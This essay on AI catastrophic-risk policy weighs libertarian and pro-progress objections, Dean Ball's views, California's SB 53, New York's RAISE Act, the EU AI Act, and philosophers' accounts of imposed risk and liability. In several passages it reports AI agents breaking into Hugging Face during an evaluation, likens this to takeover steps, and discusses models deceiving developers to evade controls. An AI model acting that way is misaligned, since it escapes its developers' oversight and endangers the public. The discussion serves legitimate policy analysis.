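# AI Catastrophic Risk as a Special Case in Policy, and the Libertarian and Pro-Progress Objections

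## What is being disputed, and by whom

Most proposals to regulate artificial intelligence deal with ordinary harms, such as biased hiring software, invasions of privacy or lost jobs. A smaller set deals with disasters, such as an attack on a power grid, an engineered epidemic or a system that its developers can no longer stop. Some people who want few or no new AI rules accept the catastrophe exception, the view that such disasters warrant special rules even if AI otherwise needs none. Many libertarians and advocates of technological progress reject it, and the disagreement has recurred in American technology policy since 2024.

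Dean Ball (2026), in *Before Leviathan Wakes*, wants the state to manage catastrophic risk, although he belongs to a camp that usually opposes regulation. Ball was the main staff drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, according to the notes to The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. He calls himself a classical liberal, roughly a libertarian who accepts some role for the state in defence, infrastructure and maintaining a stable business environment. He opposes laws on algorithmic discrimination, pricing and addiction. He also opposes official rules on misinformation, pauses and bans on AI development, and taxes to protect jobs from AI. He would repeal entire areas of existing law to make room for robots and self-driving cars.

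Ball gives four reasons. Catastrophes are very bad, so fewer would be better. States exist in large part to provide national defence, so protecting people from large-scale destruction is part of their job. Companies have little incentive to prevent a disaster so large that it would bankrupt them however they responded. Finally, the state will step in anyway, because no national-security agency will ignore software that can be used as a weapon. Ball would rather set limits on the state's role early than watch officials take over the technology.

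Ball uses "catastrophe" to mean misuse, in which people do great harm with an AI system. He says this danger is no longer hypothetical, since some systems might now help attackers cripple hospitals, banks and power plants, and he expects biological weapons to become a real problem soon. He is sceptical of existential risk, which he describes as the notion that AI itself will want to kill or enslave humanity.

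### The terms

Catastrophic risk is the risk of a single event that causes mass casualties or billions of dollars in damage. American bills on frontier AI, the most capable current models, commonly set the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists briefing for policymakers, lists the usual examples: large-scale cyberattacks and the spread of chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons.

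Existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, is narrower and more disputed. In *The Four Fault Lines in AI Policy*, Rinehart (2024) described it as the worry that an AI agent might go rogue and cause extinction or permanent global totalitarianism.

Rinehart and Ball both tie the size of the disaster to its cause, but the two are separate questions. Misuse is one route to catastrophe, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions, is another. Either could in principle cause human extinction or a smaller disaster. A terrorist with an AI-designed pathogen might threaten the whole species, while an uncontrolled system might do nothing worse than black out a region. Rejecting the idea of a machine uprising therefore doesn't rule out existential risk, and people who think extinction is far-fetched may still have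 reason to worry about loss of control.

Some remedies impose duties before any harm occurs, such as testing, licensing and disclosure, while liability makes a company pay after harm has happened. A driving test is an example of the first and a lawsuit over a crash is an example of the second, though the prospect of a lawsuit also makes people drive more carefully. Libertarians tend to prefer liability because it leaves decisions to the people building the technology and charges them only for damage actually done. Ball doesn't fit neatly here either, because he especially dislikes the way American courts have begun to let judges and juries second-guess how companies design their algorithms.

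### The parties

Libertarians and classical liberals start from permissionless innovation, the principle that new technology should be legal by default and that correction should wait until harms appear. They contrast it with the precautionary principle, which holds that a serious possible harm justifies restriction before the harm is proven. Their best-known institutions in this dispute are three Washington think tanks: the Cato Institute, the R Street Institute and the Competitive Enterprise Institute, the last of which has long opposed federal regulation in general.

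Libertarian views on AI vary more than the slogans suggest. In *No, AI Is Not About to End the World*, published by Cato, Jennifer Huddleston (2026) wrote that society has found better answers to such worries than shutting down innovation. In *The AI Future*, also published by Cato, Kevin Frazier (2026) rejected predictions of both doom and endless prosperity and called for incremental governance that respects rights. Their colleague Juan Londono has written that a light touch still allows the government to act, so long as it avoids rigid rules before anyone understands a technology's benefits.

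Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who has argued for permissionless innovation for over thirty years, also allows for exceptions. In the institute's *Weekend Interview*, he accepts stronger grounds for precaution when a harm is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic". This test is demanding because a harm must meet all five conditions. Few people doubt that a mass-casualty attack would be catastrophic and irreversible, but the parties disagree about whether one is probable or immediate. Thierer can therefore hold to his principle and accept that exceptions exist, yet still refuse to make one for catastrophic risk from AI.

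The progress movement is a loose community that studies and promotes scientific, technological and economic progress. It has no single line on AI risk. Ted Nordhaus's old territory, the quarrel between environmentalists and defenders of technology, supplied one 2026 contribution,

*p(Doom) Is Stupid* appeared in Breakthrough Journal, the magazine of the research institute that Nordhaus co-founded. The article, by two long-standing champions of technology, dismisses p(doom), the habit of quoting a personal probability that AI will destroy humanity. But it accepts that governments, criminals and others could do terrible damage with AI, and that public authorities need to account for this.

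Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a mostly online movement of engineers, founders and investors that took shape around 2022. Its members regard faster technological growth, especially in AI, as good in itself, and they treat most talk of AI catastrophe as a pretext for control. They usually agree with the libertarians on legislation, though they argue more from growth than from individual rights.

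Effective altruists try to do the most good per unit of effort, and their movement was an early and large source of money and staff for work on AI risk. Rinehart, a sceptic and an established Washington analyst, met about a dozen newcomers with loose ties to the movement in the year before August 2024. He reported that existential risk motivated nearly all of them and that only one knew about the First Amendment problems he thinks AI regulation faces. This is one analyst's impression of a small group, and it is now two years old.

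AI safety advocates are a wider group, many of whom have no connection to effective altruism. Paul Christiano, who co-invented a training method behind ChatGPT and later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency, holds one of the more alarmed positions. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. Campaign groups ask for specific government powers. Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, accepts that private firms might one day check AI models for safety, provided that the government approves those firms and can always act when they fail.

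These groups overlap a good deal. Many safety advocates want more nuclear power, more housing and faster growth, and some describe themselves as libertarian on most other matters. A libertarian who judges policies by their results opposes regulation largely because it slows technology down. If that person comes to believe that one particular technology may kill everyone, they no longer see slowing it down as a drawback. Arguing that regulation is slow and clumsy will not change their mind, because they have already taken that into account.

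Some people also have ties to more than one camp. The Roots of Progress Institute's profile *Dean Ball* lists his subject as AI and classical liberalism. The institute is a leading progress organisation. In 2026 Ball announced that he was leaving a think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation, for OpenAI. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Critics have accused Ball of secretly working for regulatory capture, in which regulation is bent to serve the companies it governs, or of being a "closet EA". He denies both.

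### Three questions in one

The dispute conflates three questions: whether the risk is real, whether markets and courts fail to handle it, and whether the state would do better. The usual argument for treating catastrophic AI risk as a special case holds only if the answer to all three is yes, and the evidence for each comes from a different source.

People often agree about whether the risk of misuse is real but disagree about loss of control. An interviewer for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, told Ball that belief in loss of control is probably the best single predictor of a person's views on AI governance. This was the interviewer's impression, and Ball is a partial counterexample because he thinks loss of control is unlikely but still supports rules.

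The same event can support both views. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Christiano thinks the agents followed nearly the same steps as a takeover attempt would, except that they did not treat humans as obstacles or aim to seize full control. The Breakthrough writers see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, but they are also concerned, because software can do damage without a will of its own. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* is more sceptical. It argues that AI will transform the economy over decades, that people and organisations will mostly stay in control, and that the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent. It still counts misuse as a risk but proposes different remedies.

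Ball's own list has since grown. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), an essay drawn from a Harvard lecture, warns that people could lose their primacy over world affairs because each business finds it sensible to hand one more decision to machines. This could happen without anyone misusing AI or any AI rebelling. The outcome would fit many definitions of existential risk, though hardly the one he had dismissed earlier. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, a hostile account of the lecture, describes him as willing to give up certain classical liberal principles to prevent it.

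Whether markets and courts fail is a question of economics and law. *Radical Optionality* makes the standard argument that they do, because competition pushes companies to hurry and underinvest in safety, while the gravest harms fall on people outside the company. Defenders of the market reply that developers must also satisfy investors and insurers. One reader made this case in a comment on Ball's essay, arguing that a company with a credible reputation for safety should get cheaper capital and better insurance terms. But the reader was discussing harms below the catastrophic threshold, so someone could agree entirely and still think that pressure from investors and insurers fails for the catastrophic risks Ball treats as an exception.

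Many people doubt that a government would handle a danger well even where a market handles it badly. They may think that an AI-assisted epidemic is possible and that no lawsuit could deter it, yet still expect a regulator to be late, ill-informed or busy with something else. Ball made a version of this argument in *The Political Economy of AI Regulation* (2024). He reasoned that AI would eventually threaten the incomes of teachers, doctors and lawyers, and that these groups have political influence over regulators. An agency with the power to oversee AI models would therefore drift into policing how people use them. He now supports a narrow state role, with private institutions standing between the government and the AI companies.

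Others accept the danger but favor other protections. The libertarian magazine Reason, in *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us or Kill Innocent People* (2026), calls AI's potential for mass surveillance and autonomous warfare scary, but regards regulation and government control as dangerous and counterproductive. It argues that developers should build restraint into the models, much as privacy activists built encryption. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* considers the philosopher Nick Bostrom's harder case of a technology so destructive that only worldwide real-time surveillance, perhaps in place before its invention, could contain it. The essay grants for the sake of argument that such a technology exists, but argues that the surveillance is neither necessary nor sufficient, since vaccines, drugs and protective equipment can also reduce the danger.

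Ball's prediction that the state will step in anyway is separate from all three questions. He is comparing a small role for the state, defined in advance, with a larger one that security officials improvise, and someone who expects little good from either can still prefer the small one. He thinks most libertarians who share his fear of the larger role have avoided the choice by denying that catastrophic risks exist. If he is right, they have let their distrust of state intervention decide a factual question about the dangers of pathogens and software.

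## How laws separate AI catastrophe from ordinary harm

A legislature that accepts the catastrophe exception has to define a catastrophe and decide which companies must guard against one. California was the first American state to do so for frontier AI. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The law is milder than SB 1047, the 2024 bill that Newsom vetoed, as the law firm Goodwin explained in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

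### California's definition, clause by clause

SB 53, reproduced in the legislation archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), starts from the size of the harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in share prices doesn't count as property damage, however large.

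The harm must arise from a single incident, and the model must have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

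On a plain reading, the cyberattack clause in California's definition, unlike the weapons clause, covers only attacks that a model carries out largely without human supervision. If a criminal gang used a model to write malicious code but directed each step of an attack on a hospital network, the attack would fall outside the definition, however many patients died. Ball's main example of misuse, in which attackers cripple hospitals, banks and power plants, would qualify only if the attackers left the model to work largely by itself.

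SB 53 also excludes risks from information that people could find in substantially similar form outside an AI model, so a chatbot that repeats a chemistry textbook creates no catastrophic risk under the law. It exempts lawful activity by the federal government, as well as harm from a combination of programs if the frontier model did not materially contribute to that harm.

Two further numbers determine which companies the law covers. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning, and anyone who trains one is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together have annual revenue above $500 million. The law therefore covers companies based on the size of their training runs and their revenue, whether or not anyone has shown that their models could hurt people. The casualty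 and damage figures describe what a covered company must then look for.

Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Developers may not retaliate against safety staff who report a serious danger.

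Large developers must also publish and follow a framework that explains how they test for catastrophic capabilities, what they do about the results and how they protect their models from theft. They publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model, and normally send the state a summary of the risks from internal use every three months. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from large developers.

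SB 53 has each company it covers write its own safety framework, and the state can penalise the company for breaking the framework or misleading the public about it. The law sets no safety standard and requires no licence. For a libertarian, this is about as light as a rule that applies before any harm occurs can be. A safety advocate might reply that a company with a weak framework can comply fully.

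### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has moved close to California's law since it was enacted in December 2025. The enacted version set its harm threshold at 100 deaths, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), and identified large developers by their spending on computation. A later amendment replaced this spending test with California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Another legal summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, confirms that the computation and revenue thresholds now match California's.

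The remaining differences make New York somewhat stricter. The amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as published by the New York State Senate, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. A large developer may not build or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the regulator's costs. The statement lists owners, addresses and contacts and needn't show that a model is safe, so the requirement is closer to registration than to licensing. But the new office can add reporting requirements by regulation, which will concern people who worry about agencies expanding.

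The European Union chose a much looser category. Its AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the European Commission's text of *Article 3* defines without a threshold for deaths or damage. The risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, be able to spread at scale, and have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. "Most advanced" means matching or exceeding the best models on record. In principle, a model could therefore leave the class without becoming safer, if better models overtook it.

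*Recital 110*, an explanatory paragraph of the Act, shows how broad the category can be. Like the American laws, it lists weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but it also includes bias, disinformation, invasions of privacy and effects on democratic processes. Someone who, like Ball, wants special rules for catastrophe but none for misinformation or algorithmic discrimination could accept California's list and still reject this one.

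The EU also sets its computation threshold ten times lower. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, a model is presumed to belong in the class if its training takes more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can also designate models on other grounds. A provider can contest the presumption by showing that its model's capabilities pose no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Providers of models in the class have duties that include evaluation, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), risk reduction and protection against theft, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025).

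| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU systemic-risk class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Same as California | No figure |
| Training computation | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 creates a presumption |
| Revenue line for the fuller duties | More than $500 million a year | More than $500 million a year | None |
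| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Serious incidents, to the Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties from August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026 |

For a company with $20 billion in annual turnover, the maximum European penalty is $600 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California. The Commission can also evaluate models and restrict access to the market, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. But its evaluation unit is small for the job, with 36 people in total according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

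A fixed computation threshold also becomes outdated. Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that tens of models would probably pass the European threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to moving it despite requests from experts and governments. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), the Commission had listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year but had put off work on the other criteria for systemic risk. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend each year from January 2027 whether to update the definitions, but the legislature would have to make any changes.

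### The model, the use or the company

All these laws use a property of a model to decide who is covered. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that this is a mistake and that frontier rules should apply to companies, chosen by something like annual spending on AI research. Its sample clause covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, published the paper in July 2025, nearly three months before SB 53 became law.

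A threshold based on training computation makes most sense if a model's capability, and therefore its potential danger, comes mainly from training. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that does better when it has longer to reason about a question, and o1-mini, a far smaller version that could beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. SB 53 partly addresses this problem by counting the reinforcement learning used to train such models to reason, but it doesn't count the computation a model uses while it answers.

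Even the training total is hard to define. A developer may use one model to generate training data for another, or restart a failed run from a saved copy, and lawmakers must decide whether to count that work. If two states decide differently, the same model could be covered in only one of them. Companies would also have a reason to keep their models just under the threshold.

Lawmakers could instead apply the rules to any model that shows a dangerous capability. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that this would give developers a reason not to look for such capabilities, even though the public depends on developers for most of what it knows about these dangers. They add that some risks aren't tied to any particular model, such as a foreign government stealing a valuable training method or an employee sabotaging the company's security systems.

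Some writers compare AI companies with banks. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. But a bank can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight through a failure in its own procedures, so regulators watch the bank. The analogy fits companies that keep changing their models and run them on their own computers. It fits less well when a company publishes a model for anyone to download and loses control over how people use it.

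Critics of both approaches would regulate AI where people use it. The same model may draft a letter and adjust a ventilator, but only the second use puts a patient at risk, and health regulators already know hospitals. Banking and aviation authorities also know their own industries. Such rules would leave developers free to experiment and would not require a new agency.

Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that use-based rules can be more burdensome. Their example is HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI used in decisions about jobs, loans, insurance and much else. A business that advertised a vacancy on social media might have needed an assessment, because an algorithm chose who saw the ad. This is a fair criticism of HB 1709, but the bill would have applied one broad discrimination rule to the whole economy, so we can infer little from it about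 what would happen if bank examiners looked at how banks use AI.

Their better argument is that a user can't detect or repair a fault that arose in training. A hospital, for example, can't find out whether a model has learned to deceive its testers. Sector rules also don't cover terrorists, who don't work in a regulated industry. Such rules can still protect the targets, for instance by requiring electricity companies to harden their networks, and that may be worth more than any report from a developer. But they don't cover an accident inside an AI laboratory before the model is in use. Lawmakers could close that gap by treating frontier AI development as its own sector, but that looks much like regulating the company.

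SB 53 uses computation and revenue to determine which companies are covered, but its duties concern how a company manages itself, including its internal use of models. Ball and Ramakrishnan had allowed that such a hybrid could be a sensible intermediate step. Because the law tests revenue, a laboratory with billions from investors but nothing yet on sale would escape the fuller duties, a gap that a spending test would close.

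### Four hard cases

If an AI agent committed ten thousand frauds averaging a little over $100,000 each, the total would pass $1 billion, and theft by false pretences is on California's list. But the loss must come from a single incident, and these are probably ten thousand incidents. If the agent took the same sum from one bank in an afternoon, the theft would qualify. California therefore separates catastrophe from ordinary crime by how concentrated the loss is, even though the victims lose just as much in total. SB 53 doesn't define "incident", so a prosecutor could argue that one agent's campaign was a single incident. Europe's wording would cover the campaign more easily because it depends on whether harm can spread at scale.

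A chatbot linked to individual suicides falls further outside the American definition. Each death is a separate event, and a conversation that worsens someone's despair is hard to fit under weapons, autonomous crime or escape from control, so even a thousand such deaths might not count. States are addressing these harms through other bills, including proposals on companion chatbots and mental health treatment (ZwillGen, 2025). In Europe, the frontier rules could cover the same harm because the Commission's list of large-scale dangers includes harmful manipulation (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). But people could still dispute whether a given case reached the necessary scale.

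The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents killed or injured nobody, and nothing suggests it caused $1 billion in damage. California's SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control that causes even one injury, so that provision doesn't cover the break-in. It could be reportable only under a clause on models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. That clause excludes evaluations designed to elicit the deception, but a test of hacking skill might not be such an evaluation, so lawyers could argue about whether the break-in was reportable at all. California's reporting duty depends mostly on injuries, which is a serious gap for anyone who regards near misses as the best available warning.

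European officials can use the EU AI Act to investigate before anyone is injured. On August 29, 2026, the Commission's AI Office sent its first binding requests for information, some of them about model security and outside evaluation, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Andrš (2026) warned in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may also cover models that a company never releases.

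The last case is a model that could help someone make a pathogen but took less than 10^26 operations to train. SB 53's main duties don't apply to it, and reporting an incident is voluntary. Some of the law's whistleblower protections cover smaller models, but only for staff of companies that have also trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. New York's original law covered small models trained on the output of larger ones if the computation cost more than $5 million, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The amended text has no such clause. The EU can designate a model below its own compute threshold, and European Commission guidance on AI agents says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

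California's legislators knew about this gap and wrote into SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that regulating large companies wouldn't solve the problem. If dangerous capabilities spread widely, they think governments might consider strict limits on who may possess powerful models, but they warn that such limits would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They favour heavy spending on protecting critical infrastructure and say they have no very good answer to the rest of the problem.

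## Risk imposed on others, and damage no company could pay for

Libertarians hold that everyone has rights over their own body and property, and that violating those rights justifies using force in response. If training a dangerous AI model violates the rights of the people it endangers, a libertarian can support a rule against it without making an exception for AI. The difficulty is that most of those people will probably never be harmed, because a company might run only a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster.

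Libertarian writers argued about such cases long before anyone trained a frontier model, using factories, aeroplanes and revolvers as their examples.

### Whether a risk violates anyone's rights

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) is the best-known philosophical defence of a minimal state, one that does little more than protect people from force, theft and fraud. Nozick concedes that risk is a serious problem for his own side. If an act violates someone's rights when its expected harm (the harm multiplied by its probability) passes some threshold, believers in natural rights can't easily set that threshold above a penny, because they say that stealing a single penny is a violation. A one-in-a-million chance of destroying a $100,000 house has an expected harm of ten cents, so a penny threshold would forbid it, along with almost everything else. Nozick could not think of a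 principled way to set a higher threshold.

Nozick considers three ways to treat a risky act. A society could ban it and punish anyone who does it, even if nobody gets hurt. It could allow the act if the person pays those who are actually hurt. Or it could require the person to pay everyone exposed to the risk. Nozick thinks the last option is the fairest but enormously cumbersome, because someone has to calculate and deliver a vast number of small payments. It is especially attractive when the danger is death. Nobody can compensate the dead, so paying people to bear the risk while they are alive may be the next best thing.

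Paying only the injured is simpler, but some people who cause harm have neither the money nor the insurance to cover it. Nozick asks, "Why should some have to bear the costs of others' freedom?" Yet he also thinks that a society that banned every risk without financial cover would hardly be free. Under his compromise, the principle of compensation, people may forbid a risky activity but must compensate anyone the ban puts at a special disadvantage. If they stop an epileptic from driving, for example, they owe him something towards his taxis, because almost everyone else drives. They owe nothing to a manufacturer barred from using a very risky but efficient process. He loses his most profitable option, but he can still earn a living in other ways, as everyone else does.

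An AI company that wants to train a dangerous model looks much more like the manufacturer than the epileptic. Training frontier models isn't a normal part of people's lives, and the company could sell something safer. A follower of Nozick could therefore support banning a sufficiently dangerous training run without compensating the developer. An uncompensated ban on ordinary people running capable models on their own computers would be harder to justify, especially if doing so became as common as driving. Nozick's principle can be used to decide who should bear the cost of a ban, but he never says how dangerous an activity must be before anyone may ban it.

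Nozick fills part of that gap with an argument about fear. If the law allowed assaults as long as the attacker paid afterwards, people would live in dread, and nobody would compensate those who were frightened but never attacked. He thinks this is a good reason to prohibit assault outright. The argument is awkward for AI because it gives weight to fear even when the fear is unfounded. A successful scare campaign would therefore strengthen the case for a ban, and the argument would give no reason to ban something whose danger nobody had noticed.

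Nozick's remarks on small risks that add up are more useful. Several people may each impose a risk too small to worry about, while the total is alarming. If ten companies each had a 0.1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the combined chance would be about 1% per year, even though each company would be under a 0.5% limit. Stopping all ten would be stricter than necessary, but somebody has to decide which may continue. Nozick says that in a society without a state nobody has the right to make that choice. This result is uncomfortable for libertarians because it gives a central authority a job that private parties can't easily do.

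Murray Rothbard's *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution* (1982) gives a much stricter answer. Rothbard, an economist who wanted private institutions to replace the state, would let the law forbid only physical invasions of a person or their property. Nobody may use force until someone else begins an "overt act" of aggression. Pointing a gun at a person counts, but frowning at them or merely owning a gun doesn't. Rothbard approvingly quotes the legal theorist Randy Barnett, who requires the act to be more than "risky" and to show a specific intent to commit a crime. People must bear the remaining danger, which Rothbard calls the proper burden of risk.

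Rothbard argues that the law can't reduce risk overall. If the law lets you shoot a man because he looks threatening, you are safer, but everyone who looks threatening is in more danger. He adds that risk is subjective, so there is no social total to minimise. The argument is persuasive about two strangers in a street but much less so about a laboratory that stores a deadly virus. Requiring the staff to lock the freezer takes some of their time and money, but it doesn't put them in equal danger of death, and it may save a great many lives.

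Rothbard also requires plaintiffs, even in civil cases, to prove a strict chain of cause and effect beyond a reasonable doubt. Statistical correlation isn't enough. He considers smoke that people can see or smell an invasion in itself, but gases and low-level radiation that the senses can't detect become unlawful only when a victim proves harm. He quotes another writer's complaint that victims of air pollution can almost never prove which polluter hurt them, and replies that if this is true, "then we must assent uncomplainingly."

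A company trains a model on its own computers without invading anyone else's person or property, so on Rothbard's principles strangers have no claim against it until something goes wrong. If a criminal later uses the model to attack a hospital, the aggressor is the criminal, not the developer.

Loss of control is harder to classify. Rothbard supports strict liability, under which whoever causes an invasion must pay for it, however careful they were. If a model that breaks into a hospital's network by itself is a tool, then whoever was operating it owes damages. Strict liability is tougher on companies than the ordinary negligence rule, which excuses a defendant who took reasonable care. But Rothbard rejects the doctrine that employers must answer for wrongs their employees commit, so a court that saw the model as something like an employee might let the company off. He also argues that only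 individuals can act, not corporations. The victims might then be able to sue a few engineers but not reach the company's money.

Rothbard would still let courts stop a dangerous activity once someone had proved the danger. If radio waves turned out to cause cancer, for example, a victim who proved the connection could have the broadcasts stopped. That could work for a harm that builds up slowly and leaves time for medical research. With a single large disaster, the proof would come only when the disaster happened. The economist Bryan Caplan, in *Bet On It Book Club*, argues that the article in practice gave up Rothbard's earlier strict position on pollution. Victims can hardly ever meet the standard of proof, so their absolute right is worth little to them.

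The economist David Friedman, another libertarian who would do without the state, shows in *The Machinery of Freedom* that if every risk counted as a violation of rights, ordinary activities would need the consent of everyone they might harm. Suppose someone plays Russian roulette with the revolver pointed at your head. Nearly everyone agrees that you may knock it out of his hand. If your right is absolute, the same should hold for a revolver with a million chambers. But then a pilot who takes off with enough fuel to fly a thousand miles would need permission from everyone living within that distance, because he imposes a tiny chance of death on each of them. Friedman adds that if you had no right to put a single molecule of pollution on your neighbour's land, you would need his consent to breathe out, since carbon dioxide is a pollutant.

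One answer is that only significant risks count. Friedman replies that someone must then decide what is significant, and that defenders of taxation could argue in the same way that taxes do no real injury because people get so much in return. Libertarian philosophers have worked on his problems for decades. J. C. Lester has criticised the answers given by Walter Block, a follower of Rothbard. In a later reply to Block, Lester treats low-level radiation as a real but trivial imposition on people who haven't consented to it. Grading impositions by size seems sensible, but someone still has to decide which ones are trivial.

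Friedman's argument defeats the claim that any risk from AI training, however small, violates everybody's rights, but it doesn't show that a large risk violates no one's rights. Training a model with a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing a disaster is like flying the private plane. But if the model has a 1% chance of killing everyone on Earth, training it is like pointing a revolver with one bullet in a hundred chambers at each person and pulling the trigger. Few libertarians would allow that just because the shooter had good intentions. People who accept this are disagreeing about how likely a disaster is, which is a question of fact.

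Friedman himself abandons the principle in extreme cases. He would steal a piece of equipment worth $100 if that were the only way to stop an asteroid that was otherwise certain to kill everyone tomorrow. He can also imagine a war in which he would want a military draft, though he thinks a government with that power would be much more likely to use it when it shouldn't. Both cases assume that disaster is otherwise certain or nearly so, which nobody can say about AI. But they show that even a committed libertarian may accept that a great enough danger could justify a government power in principle, and still object to it because he expects officials to misuse it.

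### What a company stands to lose

Libertarians who judge rules by their consequences usually want the person who causes harm to pay for it. Friedman explains that if the payment equals the damage, people will take a risk only when the benefit to them exceeds the harm to others. If the authorities catch only one thief in ten, the fine should be ten times as high. But he notes that offenders are less likely to be able to pay larger fines, so another punishment, such as prison, becomes necessary.

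The economist Steven Shavell analysed this as the judgment-proof problem. A defendant is judgment-proof when it doesn't have the money to pay what a court orders. Suppose a company has assets worth A and a probability p of causing harm H. If it could always pay in full, its expected cost would be p × H. But it can't lose more than it has, so its expected cost is p times the smaller of A and H. Liability therefore works as intended when the harm is smaller than the company's assets, but when the harm is larger, the company has no financial reason to avoid the damage beyond A.

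In *Before Leviathan Wakes*, Ball gives four reasons for accepting rules on catastrophic risk, and one of them applies this idea to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He imagines someone using an Anthropic model in a cyberattack that does $5 trillion in damage when the company is worth $800 billion. A lawsuit for the full amount would demand far more than the company could pay, so Ball thinks it has little incentive to spend money on prevention.

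Suppose the attack has a 1% chance of happening and some precaution would halve that chance. Society's expected loss would fall from $50 billion to $25 billion, but the company's would fall only from $8 billion to $4 billion. If the precaution cost $10 billion, buying it would leave society $15 billion better off but the company $6 billion worse off, so the company wouldn't buy it. It would buy the same precaution for $3 billion. Ball therefore overstates the point a little. The prospect of losing $800 billion gives the company a strong incentive to be careful, but only about a sixth as strong as if it bore the full loss.

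Companies also grow in value. An October 2026 opinion article in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, cites reports of an Anthropic share offering at a valuation near $2 trillion. At that valuation, halving the risk saves the company $10 billion, the same amount the precaution costs.

The problem is worse for precautions that limit the damage without making an attack less likely. Suppose a safeguard would reduce the damage from an attack from $5 trillion to $1 trillion. If the chance of an attack is 1%, the safeguard is worth $40 billion to society. A company worth $800 billion would be ruined either way, so it gains nothing.

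| Precaution against a 1% chance of a $5 trillion attack | Value to society | Value to a company worth $800 billion | Value to a company worth $2 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the chance | $25 billion | $4 billion | $10 billion |
| Limit the damage to $1 trillion | $40 billion | Nothing | $10 billion |
| Limit the damage to $100 billion | $49 billion | $7 billion | $19 billion |

These figures rest on assumptions that favor the liability system. They assume that victims always win, though a court might well blame the attacker instead of the developer, and that victims can collect the company's full market value. Much of that value depends on expected future profit, little of which would remain after the company had helped cause $5 trillion in damage. On the other hand, the formula includes only money. The people who run AI companies may also care about strangers for moral reasons,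 and would themselves be among the casualties of a large enough disaster.

Company law limits the loss further, because under limited liability shareholders can lose no more than they invested. The Common Dreams article calls this a privilege that the state grants on the understanding that companies' harms are insured, regulated or otherwise compensated. It argues that no insurance policy or fund can compensate for an existential harm, and that the only remedy is regulation in advance, including licences, independent testing and the power to halt a project.

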